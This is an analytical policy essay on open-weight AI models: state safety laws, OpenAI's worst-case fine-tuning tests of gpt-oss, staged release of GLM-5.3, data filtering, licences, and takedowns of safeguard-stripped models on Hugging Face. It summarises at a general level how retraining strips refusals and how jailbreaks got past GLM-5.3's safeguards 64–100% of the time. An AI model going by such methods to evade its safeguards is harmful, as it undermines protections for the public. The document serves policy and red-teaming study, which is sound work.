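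SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a company could comply by writing and following a framework that never mentions retraining. But the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company whose tests produced alarming results could not legally describe them as reassuring. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

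New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stronger bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. As in California, a developer that releases an open model has to publish its framework and a report. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days for most incidents. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

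Faster reporting makes less difference for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can find an incident in its own logs, but an open-weight developer usually has to wait for a victim, a journalist or a security researcher to report it. The 72-hour reporting period doesn't begin until the developer learns of the incident.

Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act takes a similar approach and adds independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a reader of a published summary cannot do.

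All three states assume that a company will be more careful if it has to describe its precautions publicly and can be penalized for lying about them. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect. But a company that honestly reports a serious risk can still release the model, because none of the three laws lets an official stop it.

### Testing with the safeguards removed

Anyone with an open-weight model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so its refusal rate, which developers often use to judge safety, is a poor guide to what it can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure the danger more realistically before it released gpt-oss.

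OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. OpenAI then played this role itself, using its best training methods.

The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it noticeably worse at other tasks. They also trained it further in biology and hacking and gave it tools such as a web browser.

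On long-form questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After extra training, it beat the human experts' baseline. Testing only the released version would have badly underestimated what the model could be trained to do.

The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

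Extra training did little to improve hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. On simulated company networks, every model scored zero without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

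According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the "High" level in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

The study has some important weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might have drawn more capability out of the model. They did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so those models may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested. OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the result, designed and ran the tests and made the release decision.

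The reassuring result on hacking also went out of date quickly. By September 2026, researchers at Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). OpenAI's method is still useful, but developers have to repeat it for each new model.

Few developers test open-weight models by maliciously retraining them before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported results from such testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls this testing uncommon, and adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour.

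*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that developers should evaluate open-weight models in ways that match their particular risks, instead of borrowing methods designed for closed models. It sets out four such approaches and checks 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

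These findings are a strong argument for requiring the test by law, since developers have known about it since August 2025 and have mostly not adopted it. The main difficulty is cost, since a university could hardly spend a million dollars on computing to test a modest model. A sensible rule would match the strength of the simulated attacker to the model's abilities and exempt models clearly weaker than those already available. The regulator would also need to be able to tell a serious retraining attempt from a half-hearted one, because a developer that wants a low score can easily get one by not trying hard.

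### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed guidance written specifically for these releases is voluntary. In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee it there.
- **Threat source:** who might cause harm with it, from ordinary users to groups with resources like those of a developer.
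- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do after retraining it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can prevent harm or recover from it, for example through good network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. Under the framework, developers make an overall judgement about this rather than apply a formula.

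After a skilled team strips a model of its safeguards, ordinary users can download the altered version. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk on the grounds that only experts could remove the safeguards.

The resilience test is hard to apply to open-weight models. Tse and colleagues say that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, and a developer that puts weights on a public website releases them in every country at once, including those with the weakest hospitals and the least secure networks. A developer that judges resilience by conditions at home will underestimate the danger in less resilient countries.

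The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra protection | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones the release |

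The green zone is a demanding standard because it covers modified versions of a model as well as the original. Many of today's safeguards would do little to help a developer meet it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training, and an attacker could get the model itself to write those examples.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with its closed rivals. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, a model that matches them needs standard tests, and a model well below them needs only a light check. Developers should retest a model if they change its training data, tools or method of release. These rules are sensible, but the framework doesn't define "well below" in months or points. Open-weight models are about half a year behind on hacking,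 so a developer could argue for either standard tests or the light check.

### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights as an example of staged access. After the announcement on 14 August 2026, security partners examined the model first, then more customers got access through the API, and Z.AI published the weights on 28 August.

Z.AI had good reason to be careful. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the release, quotes the model's documentation as acknowledging that its hacking abilities had grown faster than expected. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a security flaw into an attack, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.AI did not release the weights on the date it had announced, which suggests that it was willing to miss a deadline.

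A month later, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques in simulated attacks and got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers concluded that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", but accepted that defenders could also benefit from it. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has campaigned for compulsory testing, so it had reasons to publicise this finding. But the GLM-5.3 figures are specific, and other researchers can check them because the model's weights are public.

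For two weeks, Z.AI's partners could study the model while the company could still change it. But once Z.AI released the weights, everyone had the same access they would have had without the delay. A staged release therefore lowers the lasting risk only if something changes in the meantime, such as the developer building stronger safeguards or defenders fixing flaws that the model can find. Two weeks is long enough to fix some software flaws, but many organisations take months to install the fixes.

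Z.AI set its own conditions for moving to the next stage and judged for itself whether it had met them. A binding rule could improve on this by setting the conditions for the developer. The developer might have to show that safeguards still worked after a set amount of retraining, or that makers of critical software had received the partners' findings and had time to act on them.

### Removing dangerous material before training

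Safeguards developers add to a finished model are fairly easy to remove, so it might be safer to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks.

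In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

So Moonshot gave up some performance that it could have advertised, but the released model was still much better at hacking than the one it replaced, probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can read complicated code and work out why it fails has learned much of what an attacker needs, and a developer can't filter that out without ruining the model as a programming tool. The published scores also don't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing nine and a half points with a little extra training.

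OpenAI had a similar experience with biology when it roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without that reduction. Halving the material is a weaker measure than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict the more encouraging studies. But it suggests that a law requiring developers to "filter" their data would achieve little unless it also required them to show that the filtering had worked.

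Even if filtering keeps a model from learning a dangerous procedure, the model can still follow the procedure if a user finds it elsewhere and pastes it into the prompt. Filtering is therefore more useful when the information is hard to find than when it is easy to find online.

Researchers have also tried to make models forget what they have learned, or to build safeguards that resist retraining. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but early. Tse and colleagues are more pessimistic about forgetting. They cite work in which researchers broke the best forgetting methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that these methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

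For now, a law can reasonably require developers to test how well their safeguards withstand tampering, but not to build safeguards that always withstand it, because nobody knows how. For a sufficiently dangerous model, requiring tamper-proof safeguards would amount to a ban on releasing the weights.

### From licensing proposals to SB 1047

Some American politicians and executives have wanted to go further and require developers to obtain a licence. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license models above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to issue the licences, but Congress never passed their plan.

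California came closest to enacting a law that could have stopped a release. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general sue those who did. Developers would not have needed a licence.

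The bill was especially controversial among supporters of open weights. An early draft required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible once others have copies. The legislature later limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. But the final version still required developers to consider derivatives, unless a modifier had spent at least $10 million on further training. Stripping a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so a developer would have had to consider such copies when deciding whether a release was reasonable.

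California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focused on large models but replaced SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm with duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports.

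Licensing has since returned informally. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's arrangements for reviewing new models as a de facto licensing system. The administration hasn't published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers or who may see it. If it leaves out open-weight models, as press reports from August suggest, the government looks most closely at the models that developers can still correct after release.

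### Could a US release licence survive the First Amendment?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are particularly hostile to a "prior restraint", a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. If publishing weights counts as speech, a law that required a licence to publish them would resemble a prior restraint.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to export encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code, the text that programmers write, but stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore persuasive authority but not binding.

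Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and people don't read them to learn what their author thinks.

An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues, to the contrary, that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The government would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the restriction and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

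Rozenshtein's argument about the weights themselves seems stronger. Being able to produce speech does not make a model speech, any more than it does a printing press. It is harder to say what a model's output expresses. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot may give an opinion that its user and everyone at the company reject, so it is hard to see whose speech that opinion is. It also accepts that some AI laws could still violate the Constitution.

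Requiring a licence before release could raise First Amendment problems even if weights aren't speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting an open release would still be an administrative prior restraint. These conclusions seem to conflict, but both could be true because researchers publish weights along with code and explanations, which are more clearly speech, and a licence requirement could delay all three.

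A court might also take a middle position. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the code was speech but let the government regulate what the code did. Under this approach, the government would have to show that requiring a licence served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would easily qualify as an important purpose. Necessity would be harder to show if a foreign company had already published an equally capable model, because blocking the American one might then protect nobody.

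The outcome would probably depend on whether Congress gave the licence the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends. The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that censored films. The Court required the board to decide quickly. If the board wanted to ban a film, it had to go to court, prove its case and get a prompt ruling, rather than leave the distributor to sue.

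Applied to weights, these protections would rule out a licensing system that let an agency delay a decision for a year or reject a model because officials disliked its answers about politics. A licensing requirement would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covered only models with specified dangerous abilities, set a short deadline for a decision, and made the government prove to a judge that the release would add serious risk. The tests would have to be finished before that deadline, so Congress would need to require them during development.

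A duty to test a model raises fewer free-speech problems than a licence, because it regulates what a company does and leaves it free to publish. A duty to report the results is more open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content, finding that it probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A court would probably be more willing to uphold a duty to report whether a model can break into a network, because such a report is more factual than one on hate speech. A state could reduce the risk further by requiring only measurements, not the company's opinions.

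## Licences and acceptable-use policies

Developers try to keep some control over a model after release by setting terms for people who download it, usually in three documents. A model card describes the model, including what it can do and how to run it. An acceptable-use policy lists uses the developer forbids, such as writing malware. A licence gives people legal permission to copy, use and change the model, and can attach conditions.

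A use policy is reliably enforceable only if the licence makes it part of the agreement. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Google's earlier Gemma models, incorporate a separate policy on prohibited uses, so anyone who breaks that policy also breaks the agreement. Many developers publish a use policy without connecting it to the licence, and some choose a licence that contradicts it.

### Qwen3.8-27B and its three documents

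Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team consists mostly of benchmark scores and instructions for running the model. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model commercially, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026).

Alibaba's *Usage Policy* is much stricter. It covers the company's "open-source models" as well as its online services. Its prohibitions include cheating in exams, predictive policing without explicit permission, and giving tailored tax or legal advice without review by a qualified professional.

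Suppose a start-up downloads Qwen3.8-27B and sells automated tax advice that no accountant checks. Qwen's acceptable-use policy forbids this, but the model's Apache 2.0 licence permits it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the licence prevails when the two conflict. The licence grants broad rights without limiting how people use the model, and its redistribution conditions leave no room for extra restrictions. Qwen's model cards didn't mention the policy when Chae and colleagues examined them in January 2026, so the start-up might never have seen it.

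Alibaba's *Model Governance* lists automated checks, human review, account limits and legal action as ways to enforce the company's rules. Most of these would work against a customer of Alibaba's cloud service. But a start-up that runs its own copy of a model, for a use the licence allows, has no account to suspend, so Alibaba could only take legal action.

Alibaba does write binding terms when its revenue is at stake. It released another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, under a custom licence published with the weights. Anyone who sells access to the model, or builds a coding or office assistant on it, needs a separate licence before using it commercially. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. The licence restricts harmful uses only by requiring people to obey the law and respect intellectual property.

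Other developers' terms have similar conflicts. OpenAI describes gpt-oss as available under Apache 2.0 but "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy". NVIDIA lists one model under its own open model licence, Apache 2.0, Google's Gemma terms and Google's prohibited-use policy, and a customer has to work out how the four apply together.

### What 500 model cards contain

Chae and colleagues, mainly at Seoul National University, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for safety-related words and recorded which models had a use policy and a licence.

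| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

In a further count, 61.4% of the models had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0. The amount of safety documentation depended on who made the model and was almost unrelated to how many people downloaded it.

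The figure for use policies depends on whether Alibaba's policy is counted for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because neither the model cards nor the licences referred to it. Including it would raise the figure to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, since a policy that downloaders never see is unlikely to influence them. The safety figure is probably too high, because many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test.

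Chae and colleagues propose improving all three documents together:

- **Model card:** a standard safety section would record which other models influenced this one, how the developer trained it to behave, and how it failed under realistic misuse.
- **Use policy:** developers would work from a common template instead of each inventing its own list.
- **Licence:** a revised version of Apache 2.0 would refer to models and outputs rather than source code, and would include the use policy as an attachment.

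The revised licence would resolve the contradiction in the Qwen example, but developers seem to be moving towards more permissive licences. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced in April that its newest open models would use Apache 2.0. Epoch AI's "restricted use" label for Gemma 4 fits Google's older terms better. DeepSeek has replaced a licence that restricted uses with the permissive MIT licence, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Businesses prefer familiar terms, and Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom use restrictions are often hard to interpret. A developer that adopts the stricter licence may therefore lose users to one that doesn't.

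### How restrictions disappear as people modify models

Even a well-written restriction is useful only if later users know about it. When someone retrains a model, the new weights keep most of the old model's abilities, but the licence appears on the new model's page only if that person copies it there.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. In October 2025 they collected information on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. To work out which models came from which, they read the field where uploaders can name a "base model", then searched the model cards and repository names for clues, such as the suffixes people add to compressed copies. This gave them 1,033,781 links between models. In a sample of 417 repositories, about 94% of their links matched those identified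 by OpenAI's GPT-5.

The researchers then used a program to search licence texts for restrictions on harmful uses. On 200 texts that a person and an AI model had also classified, 96% of the licences the program flagged were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones. They identified 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced 133,812 models derived from them, up to ten steps away, where a step could be retraining, merging or compressing a model.

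The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. If it fell smoothly at that rate, about a fifth would still display the restriction after three steps and about 7% after five. Merging adds a small extra loss. Merges of restricted and unrestricted models had a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could work out from public information which terms applied. A model fails this stricter test if an ancestor has no licence information, even if its own licence is clear. Only 38% of models passed after one step. The share rose above half at times between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models fail from there on.

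That name makes the situation sound better than it is. The horizon comes at the seventh step because the researchers set the bar at 20%. If they had required half of the models to pass, the first step would have failed. The early steps also matter most because they contain the most models.

Xu and colleagues simulated several ways Hugging Face could address this by filling in the missing licences. Copying the terms from a model's ancestors did not move the horizon until the platform fixed at least half of the unlabelled models, because many of them had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better. When the platform applied this rule to 75% of the unlabelled models, the horizon moved to about 20 steps on average, although individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

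Part of that improvement comes from the simulation's assumption that a model was restricted if none of its ancestors had clear terms. This gives an auditor an answer, but it may be wrong, since the original developer might never have wanted any restrictions.

The study covers one platform at one point in time. It measures public evidence rather than legal obligations, so a restriction may still apply after people stop mentioning it. The study also leaves out the terms attached to training data, which are hard to trace as well. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in their metadata.

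### Does copyright protect model weights?

A developer that wants to enforce its terms in court would much rather have a copyright than a contract alone. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission.

Ordinary software licences rely on copyright, which protects code as soon as a programmer writes it, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Unbundling AI Openness*. In 2008, an American appeals court ruled that the owner of open-source code could enforce licence conditions through copyright.

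Copyright may not protect model weights. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). American copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also doesn't protect purely functional things, and weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the training method, but this argument looks weak because those choices don't determine the individual weights. No court has settled the question.

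Even if copyright protected model weights, a developer could not use it to enforce every rule in a licence. Henderson and Lemley point out that American courts distinguish conditions tied to the copyright from other promises in a licence. A ban on writing spam with a lawfully obtained model lacks the close connection to copyright that a rule about distributing copies has, so the developer might have to sue for breach of contract to enforce it.

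European developers may also be able to use a separate EU right for those who invest substantially in a database. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights, including those of retrained models. However, the right protects investment in gathering existing data rather than creating new data, and training arguably creates the weights. It is also limited to database makers based in the EU, so Mistral might be able to use it, but Alibaba and Meta probably couldn't.

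Lawyers have begun to write licences around this uncertainty. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights together. Its lawyer Michael Dolan told TechTarget that weights are "basically data". OpenMDW reassures people who want to use a model freely, but it has no restrictions on use, so it doesn't help a developer that wants to limit how people use its model.

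### Who is bound, and who would sue?

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on a contract, which requires the user's agreement. Someone who clicks "I accept" before downloading a model has probably agreed to its terms. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to if users had no real notice of them.

Someone who gets the weights from a redistributor may not have agreed to any licence terms. Some developers try to solve this by requiring users to pass the restrictions on. Tencent's Hunyuan licence, quoted in the Hugging Face discussion *License...?*, requires anyone who distributes the model to include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreements. If a distributor leaves them out, Tencent may be able to sue that distributor, but it will struggle to show that the next recipient agreed to the restrictions.

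In the United States, contract terms may also fail because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims. Henderson and Lemley explain that courts in some parts of the country won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Terms that forbid building competing models are even weaker, because they may also conflict with competition law.

Normally only the developer can sue under its licence. A woman whose face appears in a fake intimate image has a strong reason to sue, but she isn't a party to the agreement between the developer and the person who made the image. The developer has less reason to sue because it has lost little or no money, especially if it gave the model away. Suing would also risk a ruling that its weights have no copyright, which would damage its position against commercial rivals.

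This may help explain why developers have done so little to enforce their licences. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices. By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, and no such case appears to have become public since. Henderson and Lemley considered image generators a perfect test case, because many people were openly using them to make intimate images that the licences prohibited.

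In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to create fake nude images of real people without their consent. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city didn't need to prove that anyone had accepted a licence.

Developers of closed models can suspend a user's account without going to court. OpenAI, for example, banned the account of a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But developers with this power disclosed little about how often they used it. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

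### What licences can still do

Licences have more influence over large companies than over anonymous users. A large company has a known address, money to lose and lawyers who read the terms before its engineers use a model. It could argue that copyright doesn't protect model weights, but a long lawsuit might cost more than complying. Z.AI's rule that very large companies must pass a security review before selling access to GLM-5.3 is therefore fairly practical, especially since these companies have to advertise the service to sell it.

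Companies that build on open-weight models don't always disclose which model they are using. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two disputes from March 2026. The coding company Cursor launched a product built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten released a model based on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file. Yuskeselieva (2026) argues in *Beyond the source code* that cloud services make this problem worse, because customers no longer see the licence even though it still applies in theory. Both disputes were about credit rather than harmful use, but they show that even well-known companies may ignore simple licence terms.

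Large companies are also not the users who cause the most concern. A bank will probably obey a ban on writing malware, but it would not have written malware without the ban. The ban does nothing to stop a criminal who has downloaded the model. The same weakness undermined Meta's ban on military use.

A licence or use policy may still matter after harm has occurred. If a developer warns against using its model to diagnose patients without a doctor, and a clinic does so, a court could treat the warning as evidence of what a careful clinic would have done. Negligence law, rather than the licence, would decide the case. The warning has to reach the clinic first, so developers have good reason to put it in the model card.

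Governments can also implement public rules through licences. The NTIA's 2024 report considered letting an agency approve a model's licence before release, and California requires some developers to revoke the licences of customers who disable AI-content labels. Under a rule like California's, the legislature sets the restriction and a public authority can penalise a developer that fails to enforce it. However, the developer still can't delete a customer's copy, and it has no agreement with someone who got the model elsewhere.

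Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will be difficult and suggest other forms of pressure, such as requiring people to acknowledge the risks before downloading a model, letting users report misuse, and having platforms remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures would make casual misuse less convenient and give more people notice of the terms, but they would have less effect on the misuse of copies that people share privately.

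Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. They worry that private terms can discourage legitimate research and competition, and they don't think companies should create legal duties by posting them on a website. A law against making intimate images of people without their consent applies to everyone within its jurisdiction, including someone who copied the model from a friend and never saw a licence.

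## Duties on sites that host models

When someone uses a downloaded model to make abusive images at home, the police may never find out who did it, but they can easily find the site that supplied the model. Large hosting platforms are few, have offices and bank accounts, and can take down a model page in minutes, so they are an obvious place for a regulator to start. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares platforms such as Hugging Face to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers" in *eSafety action prevents services 'nudifying' Australian school children*.

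But a platform can't easily judge what it hosts. Xu and colleagues counted more than 2.1 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. Spending ten minutes on each would take one reviewer about 357,000 hours, or roughly 200 years of full-time work. Most rules for hosts therefore depend on complaints.

### From complaint to removal

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes one of Hugging Face's early moderation cases, which began as a prank. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open-source language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for far-right hatred. The resulting chatbot posted on the board more than 30,000 times before Kilcher shut it off. He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it on the site.

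Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, Clem Delangue called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy to run. Staff later blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, but point out that models also contain content, because a model can reproduce text or pictures from its training data. This makes moderation harder than on a social network. A moderator can usually see what is wrong with an illegal photograph, but a file of weights is a list of numbers, so the moderator has to run the model or rely on its name, its description and other people's reports to find out what it does. Even then, the same image model may produce birthday cards for one user and fake nudes for another. Gorwa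 and Veale concluded that the platforms were regulating themselves in "a sort of regulatory vacuum".

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository and give a reason, such as a legal or ethical problem. The report opens a public discussion, where other users can see the complaint and the uploader can answer it. This works poorly for a woman who has found a model trained on photographs of her face, because her complaint may draw attention to the model. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team rather than to a public discussion.

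Staff sometimes ask for changes before they remove anything. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee with the username no-mad told the owner of an app on the site that several people had reported it, and asked the owner to add guardrails against illegal material. That is a sensible request to someone who runs an app, but it achieves less with a model that people have already downloaded.

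ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an August 2026 copy of the rules, quotes clauses that allow Hugging Face to remove content or disable access to it, and to suspend or close the account, if a warning fails. The rules are most precise about copyright. The uploader can dispute a copyright notice, and the complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. American copyright law sets out a similar procedure for platforms that want protection from liability, but it has no equivalent for complaints that a model is dangerous.

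Ollama's rules are much less detailed. Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid users to transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content" and provide for the removal of material that infringes copyright. They contain no rules specifically for uploaded models and no internal appeal process. An uploader who disagrees with a removal can go to arbitration in San Francisco, but Ollama limits its liability to $100 for users who have never owed it any money.

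### What a deletion achieves

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at 10a Labs tried to measure the spread of models whose safeguards had been removed. They searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original.

Most people who remove safeguards from models do not also redistribute copies. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, 61% of them only once, and just 24% also redistributed models. Copying is much more concentrated. The three largest redistributors published 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, together 52% of the total.

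Suppose Hugging Face wanted to reduce this supply. The originals and copies come to 11,635 repositories, and the effect of a deletion depends heavily on which ones it chooses:

| What the platform deletes | Repositories removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One original | 1 | Less than 0.01% |
| Every original | 3,471 | 30% |
| The largest redistributor's copies | 2,905 | 25% |
| The three largest redistributors' copies | 4,205 | 36% |

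Closing three accounts would remove more files than deleting every original. Deleting a single original has very little effect because it leaves an average of 2.4 copies, which are usually easier to run than the original.

However, closing the accounts would achieve less than the number of files suggests. A model remains available on Hugging Face until the original and every copy are removed. If the largest redistributor made one of a model's three copies, closing its account would leave the original and two copies available to download. Another redistributor could also convert the original again.

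Neither approach removes copies elsewhere, because Hugging Face doesn't control other registries or people's own computers. Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended models without safeguards. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. An application that gets its model from Ollama would keep working even if Hugging Face deleted its copy. If the two companies shared a list of removed files, copies on people's laptops would still remain.

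A partial test has already happened. After Garcia and colleagues collected their data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that its models persist as downstream copies. This is plausible, but they didn't publish a new count, so it is unclear how many of the 936 models are still easy to find. They also don't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the profile and models.

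Closing a large account can also delete many harmless models. The third-largest redistributor had published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were among the copies in the study. (Garcia and colleagues list its share of models without safeguards as 6%, but 364 out of 26,000 is about 1.4%.) Closing that account would delete more than 25,000 other models. A platform would do better to remove the copies individually, or to require accounts that publish thousands of models to check what they are converting.

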